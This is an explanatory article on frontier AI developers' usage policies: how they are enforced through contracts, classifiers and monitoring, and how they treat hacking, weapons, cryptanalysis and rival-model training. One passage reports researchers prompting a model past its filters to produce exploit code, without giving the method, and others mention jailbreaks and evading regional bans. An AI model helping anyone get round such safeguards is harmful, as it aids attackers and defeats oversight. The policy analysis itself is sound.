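# Acceptable-use restrictions on access to frontier AI models: scope, justification and enforcement

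## How developers control what their models are used for

A use restriction is a developer's rule that forbids some use of its AI model or allows that use only under certain conditions. Developers gather these rules into an acceptable use policy, which some call a usage policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman's 2024 survey of thirty developers, points out that websites, social media platforms and operators of public computers had such policies long before AI companies did. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) differs from those services in how much it can do. The same model can draft a lease, repair a program and explain how a virus enters a cell, so its developer cannot prevent dangerous uses just by leaving out a feature.

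OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publish long usage policies and back them with technical measures. How well those measures work depends a good deal on where the model is running.

### Routes to a model

Many people use frontier models through consumer apps such as ChatGPT or Claude. The developer runs the app and controls the servers that generate the replies, so it can filter both prompts and replies, look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require ChatGPT users to register with accurate information and forbid them to share their login.

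Businesses can send requests to a model from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The person typing may then be a customer of the business who has no dealings with the model's developer. Anthropic tries to address this through its *Commercial Terms of Service*, which make the business responsible for all activity under its account, extend the rules to the business's own users, and require it to cooperate when Anthropic asks who it is and what it is doing with the service. OpenAI also forbids its business customers to buy, sell or transfer API keys, the credentials that identify an account.

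Some customers reach a developer's models through a cloud provider. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models from several developers through a service named Bedrock, and the rules on who may read customers' prompts and outputs there changed twice in 2026. Until June, they stayed inside AWS and the developers never saw them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that month, Bedrock customers who wanted it had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them. Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps the Fable traffic itself, normally for up to 30 days, and sends none of it to Anthropic. AWS reviewers may look at what the filters flag. Anthropic's rules for its most capable models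 still apply on every platform that offers them, including clouds, but on Bedrock, AWS asks suspected customers for an explanation and can suspend their access if they don't give one.

Resellers and model routers (services that pass a request on to one of many models) raise the same difficulty, but the companies in the middle are less well known. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required anyone to get approval before giving third parties direct access to its models. An app that only uses a model to power its features does not need approval. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids unauthorised reselling, including services that route other people's requests through a consumer subscription.

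Developers give up most of their control when they take the last route and publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download these "open weights" and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor use or close accounts. Twelve of the thirty developers in Klyman's survey had published the weights of their flagship models. The developer's remaining controls are a licence, which may contain the same bans as a usage policy, and any refusals it trained into the model before release. Klyman doubted the licences' force because nobody had yet tested the legality of enforcing Responsible AI Licenses, a family of model licences with use restrictions, and few people were paid to enforce them. Klyman did expect them to deter some misuse, since most companies and users are not bad actors and may follow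 a clear rule even if nobody polices it.

A developer that keeps a model's weights to itself can cut off access after release, which it could not do for downloaded copies, but it may not know its customers well enough to cut off only some of them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models that day and asked AWS to revoke access on Bedrock. The order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as *Redeploying Fable 5*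 (2026) explains. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and API on 1 July, with cloud platforms to follow.

### Purpose, user, place and competition

The most familiar restrictions limit the purposes for which a model may be used. Anthropic, for example, forbids using Claude to create or distribute malware, but its policy allows security research on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. The exception exists because security research is dual use, meaning it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A request to find vulnerabilities in a program can read the same whether it comes from an engineer who plans to fix them or an attacker who plans to exploit them.

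How much such a ban achieves depends on uplift, meaning how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. Uplift was the central issue in the June shutdown. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its filters, and it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. However, Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted to put Fable 5 back on sale, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the concern that readers could compare with its findings.

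The wording of a request often doesn't reveal its purpose, so a developer may check who is making it instead. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets penetration-testing firms, whose clients pay them to attempt break-ins, develop exploits that the ordinary filters would block, once Anthropic has checked their credentials. On Bedrock, Anthropic restricts the programme to organisations exempt from data retention, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of automated flags that the programme requires by default.

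Limits based on location and ownership apply regardless of what a customer wants to use the model for. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban on customers in regions such as China to any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there, wherever the business itself operates. Anthropic argued that governments in those regions can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services. To enforce the rule, Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes checks on the time zones of users' computers and efforts to find relay services that pass requests through accounts abroad.

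The remaining limit protects the developer's position in the market. OpenAI forbids consumers to use its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar clause for businesses. One way to build a competing model is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The motives for these limits overlap, since Anthropic also named distillation among its reasons for the ownership rule. A developer can often spot a request for malware by reading it, but the requests used for distillation may be ordinary questions about mathematics or code, and the forbidden training takes place later, on someone else's computers.

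### From the contract to the closed account

A usage policy is binding only when a contract incorporates it. OpenAI's consumer terms require users to comply with its Usage Policies, and Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its Usage Policy by reference, so a breach of the policy is a breach of the contract. Developers can also vary the published rules for particular customers. OpenAI grants some partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. Klyman saw a problem with such private arrangements because the developer and its client know what the client may do, but regulators and the public may assume that the published policy is complete.

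Developers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests, because a contract does not stop anyone from typing them. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed some prohibited material from the training data and then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on chosen examples) to refuse requests such as those for illicit advice. Klyman distinguishes the acceptable use policy, which governs what the user may do, from a "model behavior policy", which governs what the model does. The two can differ. For example, many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid customers to write something rude.

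Developers run classifiers alongside the model. These are smaller AI systems that read requests and replies as they pass, label them as allowed or forbidden, and can block them immediately. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and AWS announced the same fallback for Bedrock customers. Classifiers can miss jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model or its filters to allow what they should refuse, and they can produce false positives by blocking permitted requests. Developers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported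 technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts routine coding and debugging more often. Because the filters are this cautious, a block is weak evidence that a user broke the rules, and Anthropic's policy tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

Monitoring works more slowly, over many requests and sometimes many accounts. It catches abuse that no single message reveals, but it requires storing the messages. Anthropic therefore introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5, conceding that the change carried "real costs for us with customers", some of whom had chosen Bedrock because no model developer could see their data there. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields from hacking and fraud to biological misuse and distillation. The report can only include operations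 that Anthropic noticed, so it shows that monitoring catches some abuse but not how much it misses.

When a developer detects a violation, it may warn the user, slow or restrict the service, or suspend or terminate access. The contracts give developers considerable discretion. Anthropic may suspend a business if it reasonably believes that the business or one of its users is breaking the rules. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension. To end the contract for a material breach, it must give 30 days' notice, during which the customer may fix the breach. OpenAI may close a consumer's account if the person breaches its terms or if their use could harm anyone, and the person can appeal. For a long time, developers disclosed little about enforcement. When Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in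 2023, all ten published what they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

### How OpenAI moved from reviewing applications to monitoring use

OpenAI began with a different method, which is outlined in the changelog at the foot of its usage policies. In 2021 the company reviewed the products that other firms proposed to build on its models. A February entry clarifies that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. In March OpenAI added detailed case-by-case requirements, and in November it revised its lists of uses it would almost always approve and uses it disallowed. By March 2022 the whole document was headed "App Review".

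OpenAI then dropped its pre-approval requirement in two steps. On 25 October 2022 it let developers go ahead after submitting an application, without waiting for approval, provided they complied with its policies. On 9 November it stopped requiring them to register applications and wrote that it would use "a combination of automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations". The changelog gives no reason beyond a phrase about an "outcomes-based approach". One possible reason is that reviewing every product in advance takes more staff as the number of products grows. Another is that a reviewer who approves a harmless-looking writing tool doesn't know what its users will write. Monitoring deals with actual use, but it lets some bad use begin before anyone stops it.

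OpenAI had less need for separate rulebooks once it stopped judging each product separately. In February 2023 it combined its use-case and content policies and added more specific guidance for industries it considered high risk. Anthropic made a comparable change the following year, merging its lists of "Prohibited Uses" and "Prohibited Business Cases" into one set of standards for consumers and businesses (*Updating our Usage Policy*, 2024). OpenAI added service-specific guidance in January 2024, then switched to universal rules for all its products and services in October 2025.

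The version that took effect on 20 November 2026 brings back some advance review. Businesses that stand between OpenAI and the people using its models now need approval, and OpenAI's own monitoring has the least information about use through them. OpenAI also requires approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. Of these, only law enforcement is new, because the October 2025 text, in the copy on the website Practice Source, already required review for the other two. The new version also details which kinds of help with training a rival model OpenAI forbids, including grading answers and selecting data. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes that passage as a clarification of existing restrictions. Ordinary developers still need no permission to launch a product.

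## What the policies forbid

Acceptable use policies vary widely in how many prohibited uses they list. In spring 2024, Anthropic's policy listed 69, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute, the Emirati developer of the Falcon models, listed six. Both figures come from Klyman's survey of thirty developers, the broadest count discussed here. The survey is now a historical baseline, because GPT-4 and Claude 3 were the leading models when Klyman collected the policies, and several developers have rewritten theirs since.

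### Thirty policies in 2024

Klyman took a list of developers from an existing database. For each one, Klyman looked for binding restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's flagship model, and finally in any separate document that the terms or licence made binding. Klyman then read every policy line by line and compiled a common list of 127 distinct bans. On a second reading, Klyman scored each policy 1 for every ban on the list that it mentioned in nearly the same words and 0 for the rest.

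The most common bans were on misinformation or disinformation and on harassment or abuse, each in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination, and child sexual abuse material or other harm to children each appeared in 21. Nine policies mentioned political content, eight medical advice, seven weapons and seven surveillance. Plagiarism and eating disorders each appeared in four.

All thirty policies forbid content that breaks the law, so they ban child sexual abuse material even when they don't mention it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer has to name it to forbid it. This may be why more policies named misinformation than child sexual abuse material. The count may not support Klyman's conclusion that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. Similarly, the 23 developers without a weapons clause still prohibited illegal bomb-making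 through their general ban on illegal content.

The counts are more informative about lawful activities, because a policy that doesn't mention a lawful activity probably permits it. All nine developers that restricted political content were startups, including Anthropic and OpenAI, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such ban. Local law also influences what developers forbid. Baidu and DeepSeek prohibited content "subverting state power" or "overthrowing the socialist system", wording that Klyman traces to Chinese regulatory guidance.

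A long list of prohibited uses doesn't necessarily make a policy strict. Developers that published their models' weights prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for other developers, although a developer can enforce very little once people have downloaded the weights. The number varied within each group by much more than the averages differed (standard deviations of 13.5 and 15.1), so the difference may mean nothing. Klyman suggests that, if it is real, one reason may be that open developers often reuse a standard licence with a long list of bans. Another may be that a ban has fewer drawbacks for a developer that can't enforce it.

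Differences between policies create work for cloud providers that offer models from many developers. Klyman measured how often pairs of policies agreed across the 127 entries, and Anthropic's agreed less than 60% of the time with those of the other developers whose models AWS distributed. He counted a shared omission as agreement, so two very short policies look alike mainly because both leave out almost everything. The low agreement is still fair evidence that AWS could not have applied one set of rules to every model it sold.

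A policy can also grow without changing what people may do. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of that year's changes as clarifications. The company had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It already prohibited this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, so it gathered them into a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anyone who repeated Klyman's count today would probably count several extra bans as a result. Some additions do look new, including controls on machinery and a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards the models.

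The same revision loosened other rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that political campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. Anthropic's election rules now focus on deception, such as automated calls that hide from voters that a machine is speaking. OpenAI still forbids all political campaigning and lobbying, as well as real-money gambling, but unlike Anthropic it has no general ban on erotic chats between adults and the model.

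### Five providers in late 2025

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared fewer developers at a later date. They collected the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) in November 2025. They began by copying out every clause of Anthropic's terms, which were the most extensive, then checked the other four against them and added whatever Anthropic lacked. These are six of their fifteen categories:

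| Type of clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compromising computer systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found | None found |
| Developing weapons | Yes | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes | None found |
| Sexually explicit content | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes | None found |
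| Conditions on high-risk uses | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic has a clause in all fifteen categories, partly because the researchers took the categories from its terms and OpenAI's. The gaps recorded for other providers are also less certain than they look. Davidson and colleagues write that all five providers had some language on fraud and on disrupting their own or other services, but their table shows nothing for DeepSeek under fraud, or for Google and xAI under computer systems. Google's rules were especially hard to determine because they were spread over terms for the Gemini API, wider API terms and a general policy on generative AI.

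Davidson and colleagues are mainly concerned that researchers may break rules aimed at other people. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, which could prevent a social scientist from using Claude to measure the mood of social media posts. A psychologist comparing chatbots with humans may need participants to believe they are talking to a person, but Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restrict passing a chatbot off as human. OpenAI required approval for national security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link to a procedure for getting it. They propose a standard addendum permitting genuine research under ethical oversight. However, they didn't interview any affected researchers, so they identified projects that the terms might block but didn't establish whether anyone had given one up.

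Davidson and colleagues worried that companies might find it hard to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as benchmarks. OpenAI's November 2026 policy has since expressly permitted research, evaluation and benchmarking that stay within its limits on training rival models. But OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests could plausibly count as either permitted evaluation or forbidden safety testing.

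Ordinary users can get into a similar bind. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort et al., 2026), a consumer-protection analysis of the terms of generative AI services, found that consumers lack necessary information, have far less power than the provider, and bear responsibilities that they "cannot materially fulfil without violating the terms". Anthropic's policy may be an example. It makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build obey its rules. An obvious way to check is to try to trick the agent into misbehaving, but the policy forbids jailbreaking the model without Anthropic's permission.

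All three studies rely on documents, which can't show whether a developer enforces a rule. Klyman reports that of 14 developers whose transparency reports other researchers had compiled, ten disclosed some general details of enforcement. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement actions under its generative AI policy.

A policy's text also cannot show whether users obey it. xAI's terms had rules on child safety, yet Davidson and colleagues describe users getting Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, sometimes from photographs of real women. They cite a count of at least 20,000 images between 25 December 2025 and the time of writing in January. They found no specific ban on non-consensual intimate images of adults at xAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek, though Anthropic's current policy has one. Some users may also have dropped a harmful plan after reading a ban, which the text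 would not show either, although Davidson and colleagues point out that most people never read the terms.

### Hacking with and without permission

Much of Anthropic's policy on hacking depends on whether the system's owner has consented to the activity. The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 forbids users to look for vulnerabilities, intercept communications or bypass a login without authorisation. The exception for security research includes bug bounty programmes, in which a company invites outsiders to find flaws in its systems and usually pays them. In every case the activity must be legal.

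Two of the bans don't mention permission. One covers malware, and the other covers denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it stops working, and tools for carrying them out. The exception for authorised research, testing and tool development still applies to both because it covers the whole section, so a security firm could write malware to test a client's defences without breaking this section of the policy. Anthropic's filters might still block the work, so the company directs such users to its Cyber Verification Program.

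The exception doesn't cover everything that security firms do. Companies often hire them to send fake phishing emails to staff, to see who clicks. The section on computer systems would allow this if the employer agreed. But Anthropic's section on fraud also forbids phishing and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access or information), and it has no exception for authorised tests. Most readers would conclude, probably correctly, that a test the employer ordered isn't fraud, but they have to work this out themselves.

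OpenAI covers the subject in one line, which forbids users to destroy, compromise or breach "another's system or property" and gives cyber activity that is abusive or malicious as an example. The word "another's" leaves people free to attack their own systems, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they may attack someone else's with the owner's consent. A hired tester, who breaches someone else's system without malice, can rely on a generous reading of the line or ask OpenAI for one of its case-by-case exceptions.

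The evidence on the other developers is older. DeepSeek had a clause on compromising computer systems in November 2025, and Google and xAI had at least some language on disrupting services. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model, like every policy that Klyman read, forbade illegal content. A general ban on illegality also makes the owner's permission relevant, since hacking laws usually depend on it.

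Breaking into a hospital's network to steal records would violate all six developers' rules. The differences in wording matter more to security professionals who want to know beforehand whether a job is acceptable. Anthropic's policy is fairly clear on this, but they have to infer the answer from OpenAI's.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Except under contracts it may tailor for certain governments, Anthropic forbids anyone to use Claude to design, produce, acquire, test or plan to deploy biological or chemical weapons, their precursors or the means of delivering them. A laboratory or employer cannot authorise a customer to do so. The policy tracker ConductAtlas reads a weapons clause in Anthropic's terms as applying "regardless of user intent".

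Another ban covers work that may not involve a weapon. Users may not modify, design or test biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" how deadly they are, how easily they spread, or how well they resist detection or treatment. Taken literally, this would prohibit some medical research, such as weakening a virus to make a live vaccine. Anthropic presumably doesn't have vaccines in mind, since the ban appears under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons". It also offers a Life Sciences Verification Program to legitimate users whose work its filters may block. That programme adjusts the filters, but the policy has no exemption for defensive biology like the one for security research.

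OpenAI's policy is again much briefer. It forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The recent revision kept this wording from the October 2025 version. Because the policy has no separate clause on altering pathogens, a vaccine researcher has less reason to fear that a literal reading would rule out their work, but also has less guidance about what OpenAI prohibits.

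Klyman counted seven developers with an explicit weapons ban in 2024, including Meta but not Google. Davidson and colleagues found no weapons clause at Google, xAI or DeepSeek in November 2025. The missing clauses make less difference because all of these developers forbid illegal use, and building a biological weapon is a crime almost everywhere.

A ban on illegal activity is less effective against lawful steps that precede it. Asking how a pathogen could spread more easily may be legal in many places, so a developer that wants to forbid the question needs a separate rule. Similarly, a licensed manufacturer can legally design a missile, but using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models to do so would break their rules unless the developer had agreed to an exception.

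### Uses that require a human

Developers often permit uses in fields such as medicine, credit and employment but attach conditions. Anthropic lists eleven areas in which a recommendation about a particular person counts as high-risk. A qualified person must review each recommendation before anyone relies on it and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. A bank that has Claude rank loan applicants must therefore have a qualified employee review the rankings properly. It must also tell the applicants that it used AI, but it need not name the model.

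Whether the conditions apply depends largely on how specific the advice is. A health service can let Claude explain how a diabetes drug works without involving a doctor, but the conditions apply once Claude recommends that a particular patient change the dose. Where the law allows, Anthropic also waives human review for certain decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim in full. If the insurer pays only part of the claim, a human has to review the decision.

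Anthropic forbids using Claude to suggest decisions in law enforcement and criminal justice, such as whom to arrest or what sentence to impose, even if an official checks every suggestion. It allows Claude to be used for asylum and immigration decisions, which can have equally serious consequences, with human review and disclosure.

Under Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the conditions on high-risk uses applied only to outputs that reached consumers. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so a company that screens job applicants internally has to comply. Davidson and colleagues found journalism among Anthropic's high-risk uses in November 2025, but Rijo reports that the 2026 revision removed it.

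OpenAI restricts many of the same uses by forbidding customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review. Its list includes some areas that Anthropic treats differently, such as law enforcement, which OpenAI allows if it has approved the use and a human reviews the decisions. OpenAI requires a licensed professional only for tools that give tailored advice of a kind that needs a licence. It has no general rule that the person affected must be told about the AI. Davidson and colleagues found a single clause on high-stakes automation in xAI's policy. DeepSeek's policy had no such section, but it restricted professional advice without a professional's input.

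Davidson and colleagues see a tension between these terms and the products the companies sell. OpenAI stated in its service terms that its services were not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health and reported that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare the same month. The tension seems slight for Anthropic, because its rules allow medical uses with review. OpenAI's position depends on a distinction between health information and diagnosis that many of its users may not know or care about.

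Anthropic's new conditions on machinery apply when Claude controls equipment that could injure someone without a human approving each action. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. Limits on speed, force or temperature must come from the equipment or a separate controller, so that a bad output from Claude can't override them.

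In its Llama 2 licence, Meta had tried to deal with similar dangers by banning uses that risked death or bodily harm, including the operation of critical infrastructure, transport technologies and heavy machinery. Klyman objected that the ban was too broad. If a robotics company used Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot, Meta could plausibly claim a violation, however safe the robot was. Anthropic's conditions would let that company go ahead if it installed the required controls.

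### The ban on new ways to break cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. These flaws lie in the mathematics on which the methods are based. As a remedy, the companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rely on different mathematics. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, kept their methods secret, and promised more safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

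Anthropic put this promise into its rules three days later. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced a ban on using Claude to develop new or improved methods of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems on which its security relies. The ban took effect the same day, whereas the company had given users five weeks' notice of its October changes.

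The part about mathematical problems makes the ban unusually wide. RSA, a common encryption method, depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. The ban appears to cover a mathematician's request to Claude for a much faster way to find them, even if the mathematician has no interest in reading anyone's messages.

An owner's permission can't solve this problem. A bank can let a tester attack the bank's server, but a new method of breaking a standard algorithm works against everyone who uses it, and the bank can't consent for them. This may be why the new filters apply even to customers in the Cyber Verification Program, although Anthropic doesn't give a reason.

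The filters run on Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. They cover attacks on today's standard algorithms, on their post-quantum replacements and on the design of secure communication protocols. Anthropic doesn't intend them to stop customers from adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptographic code or replacing outdated settings. But it acknowledges that they may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory and computational complexity theory (the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve).

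Anthropic estimates that the filters will affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, one of the three models. That figure is an average across everyone who uses Opus for any purpose. The rate could be much higher for people who work on number theory, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for them.

OpenAI promised safeguards too, but the usage policy it put into effect on 20 November doesn't mention cryptanalysis. The policy's ban on breaching another's system doesn't obviously cover attacking an algorithm on paper. If OpenAI's filters now block such work, the company may be enforcing a restriction that its customers could not have found in that policy.

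The case for Anthropic's ban is that organisations need time to replace vulnerable cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and others may take longer. A new attack that became public before then could expose many systems at once, and nobody could withdraw it.

The joint statement also contains a good argument against the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI defended their own research by writing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Outside researchers can no longer use Claude for such attempts. They can't even use it to look for new attacks on the post-quantum standards, which most need testing before the whole internet depends on them.

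The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, in support. In an essay published that week, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing legitimate research, because adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway and such findings can't be assumed to stay within one country or a few laboratories. The essay appeared four days before Anthropic announced its ban, so Goldwasser was not judging that rule, but the argument still applies at least in part. If attackers can soon get comparable help from another model, the ban gains defenders little time and deprives honest cryptographers of a useful tool. The ban would be easier to defend if other models are a year or two behind, since the delay could cover much of the migration, but only for that period. Anthropic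 has not set a date for lifting it.

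## Bans on building rival models compared with bans on harmful use

Competition clauses forbid customers from using a model or its outputs to build something that competes with the developer. OpenAI's and Google's clauses mainly cover rival models. Anthropic and xAI also forbid building rival products and services, and Anthropic forbids training any model on Claude's outputs without permission, even a non-competing one. A project that one company allows can therefore break another's terms.

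### What the clauses cover

OpenAI forbids consumers to use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and the same line appears in its *Europe Terms of Use* and *Education terms*. Businesses may not use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services", except under a "Permitted Exception". This exception may cover the uses allowed by OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023). Those terms let customers use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to train classifiers and embedding models (which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting) if they kept the classifiers and embedding models to themselves.

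OpenAI's usage policy, in effect from 20 November 2026, applies to both consumers and businesses. It forbids using OpenAI's models or their outputs to make, choose or supply training material for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for" OpenAI's models or services. A company may not have an OpenAI model write practice problems for a rival model, and a data supplier may not do this for a client, even if the supplier trains no models itself. The ban also covers old outputs, so a shop that has saved a year of conversations between its customers and a chatbot running on an OpenAI model can't later hand them over to train a rival model.

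OpenAI also forbids users from circumventing its safeguards to try to get at "protected reasoning", presumably the intermediate working that it hides from them. This ban applies whether or not the user intends to compete.

Google's terms for Gemini are also fairly narrow and mainly concern people who use the model to build a competing one. xAI's consumer terms are wider. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition On Competing Model Development* reproduces the clause from the May 2026 version, which forbids using the service or its output to develop "models or services that compete with xAI". The clause also forbids "distilling model data" but does not define the phrase.

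Anthropic's business terms forbid customers to use its services to build "a competing product or service", including a competing model, or to help anyone else do so, without its express approval. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also forbid developing competing products or services, "including to develop or train any" AI model. This wording could cover every new model, or only those that compete with Anthropic's products.

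The difference between banning rival models and banning rival products matters even to people who never train a model. Suppose a programmer uses Claude to write a chat app that runs on somebody else's open-weights model. Building the app probably breaks Anthropic's terms, because it competes with Anthropic's own app. If the programmer had used ChatGPT to write it, OpenAI's clause would not apply, because the programmer built an app, not a model.

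Anthropic's clause also gets wider whenever the company launches a product. A medical software firm that started building with Claude in 2025 had little reason to see itself as a competitor, but it might have wondered whether it was one after Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. Anthropic lets businesses use Claude to power products for their own customers, so it can't mean to forbid every product that overlaps with its own, but the clause doesn't specify how much overlap is too much.

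Anthropic's Usage Policy forbids using outputs to train an AI model without the company's prior authorisation, whether or not the model competes with Claude. Yet Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says customers may train models that don't compete, such as tools for summarising documents or detecting anomalies. It then lists forbidden uses, including general-purpose chatbots and "using Outputs as training targets for models". A training target is the answer that a model learns to reproduce, so anyone who trained a summarising tool on Claude's summaries would be using them as training targets. The help page may count as the authorisation that the policy requires, but a cautious customer would still ask for written permission.

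### Five points of comparison

The ban on hacking is a useful example of a harm-based restriction because its purpose is clear and its application depends heavily on whether the system's owner has given permission.

| Point of comparison | Ban on hacking | Competition clause |
|---|---|---|
| What act does it forbid? | Breaking into a system, or making tools to do so | Building a rival, often with harmless outputs |
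| Who suffers if someone does it? | The system's owner and users | Mainly the developer, which loses sales |
| Would it be lawful without the contract? | Usually not | Usually |
| Who can permit it? | The system's owner | The developer |
| Does the reason survive if the customer is careful? | Often not | Yes, if the reason is commercial |

Other harm-based restrictions fit the middle column less well. Some cover conduct that is lawful in many places, such as OpenAI's ban on political campaigning and Anthropic's ban on erotic chats. Others apply however careful the user is. Anthropic bans even the most secure laboratory from designing biological weapons or modifying a pathogen to make it spread more easily.

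Training a model on text that another model wrote is usually lawful, although copyright law or a customer's use of fake accounts may change that. Anthropic assigns business customers whatever rights it has in their outputs, on condition that they comply with its terms. A customer can therefore own a document and still have promised not to train a competing model on it, just as people often agree by contract not to do something with their own property. The ban comes from the agreement, not from Anthropic's ownership of the text.

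Developers lose when customers use their models to build rival ones. Anthropic complains that such customers are "using our infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors", and a company that spends heavily on a model understandably does not want to sell its rivals a quicker way to build their own. But a new rival may benefit other people by charging less or serving customers whom Anthropic turns away, whereas hardly anyone except the attacker gains from a break-in to a hospital's network.

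Under both kinds of ban, the party that can give permission is the one that would otherwise suffer the loss. A hospital can agree to an attack on its own network, and Anthropic can agree to help a competitor. This makes sense when the developer is protecting its own sales. It is harder to defend when the developer claims to be protecting the public, because it then decides what is safe for other people while having a commercial reason to refuse.

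Developers also give more guidance to customers who want an exception for dangerous work than to those who want one for training models. In its Usage Policy, Anthropic names programmes through which customers can apply for exceptions in security and life sciences, but for training it mentions only "prior authorization". OpenAI lists what it considers when granting a partner an exception to its usage policy: who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply.

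The case for banning hacking is weaker when the customer is careful. Little of the danger remains if a tester has permission, works on an isolated copy of the system and reports what it finds. The commercial reason for banning customers from building rival models applies even when they are careful, because a rival that tests its model thoroughly before release may well take more of the developer's customers than a careless one.

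### A security firm, a start-up and a university

Suppose a hospital hires a security firm to attack its booking system, and the firm asks a model to write an exploit. Anthropic's policy allows the request because the hospital has agreed to the attack, although the firm may have to join the Cyber Verification Program before the filters stop blocking it. OpenAI's policy is less clear about hired testers. No competition clause applies, because an exploit is neither a model nor a rival to ChatGPT.

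But if the firm saves the exploits and trains its own bug-finding model on them, Anthropic's rule on outputs applies, and the hospital can't waive it. Membership of the Cyber Verification Program wouldn't obviously help either, since that programme adjusts filters and has nothing to do with training.

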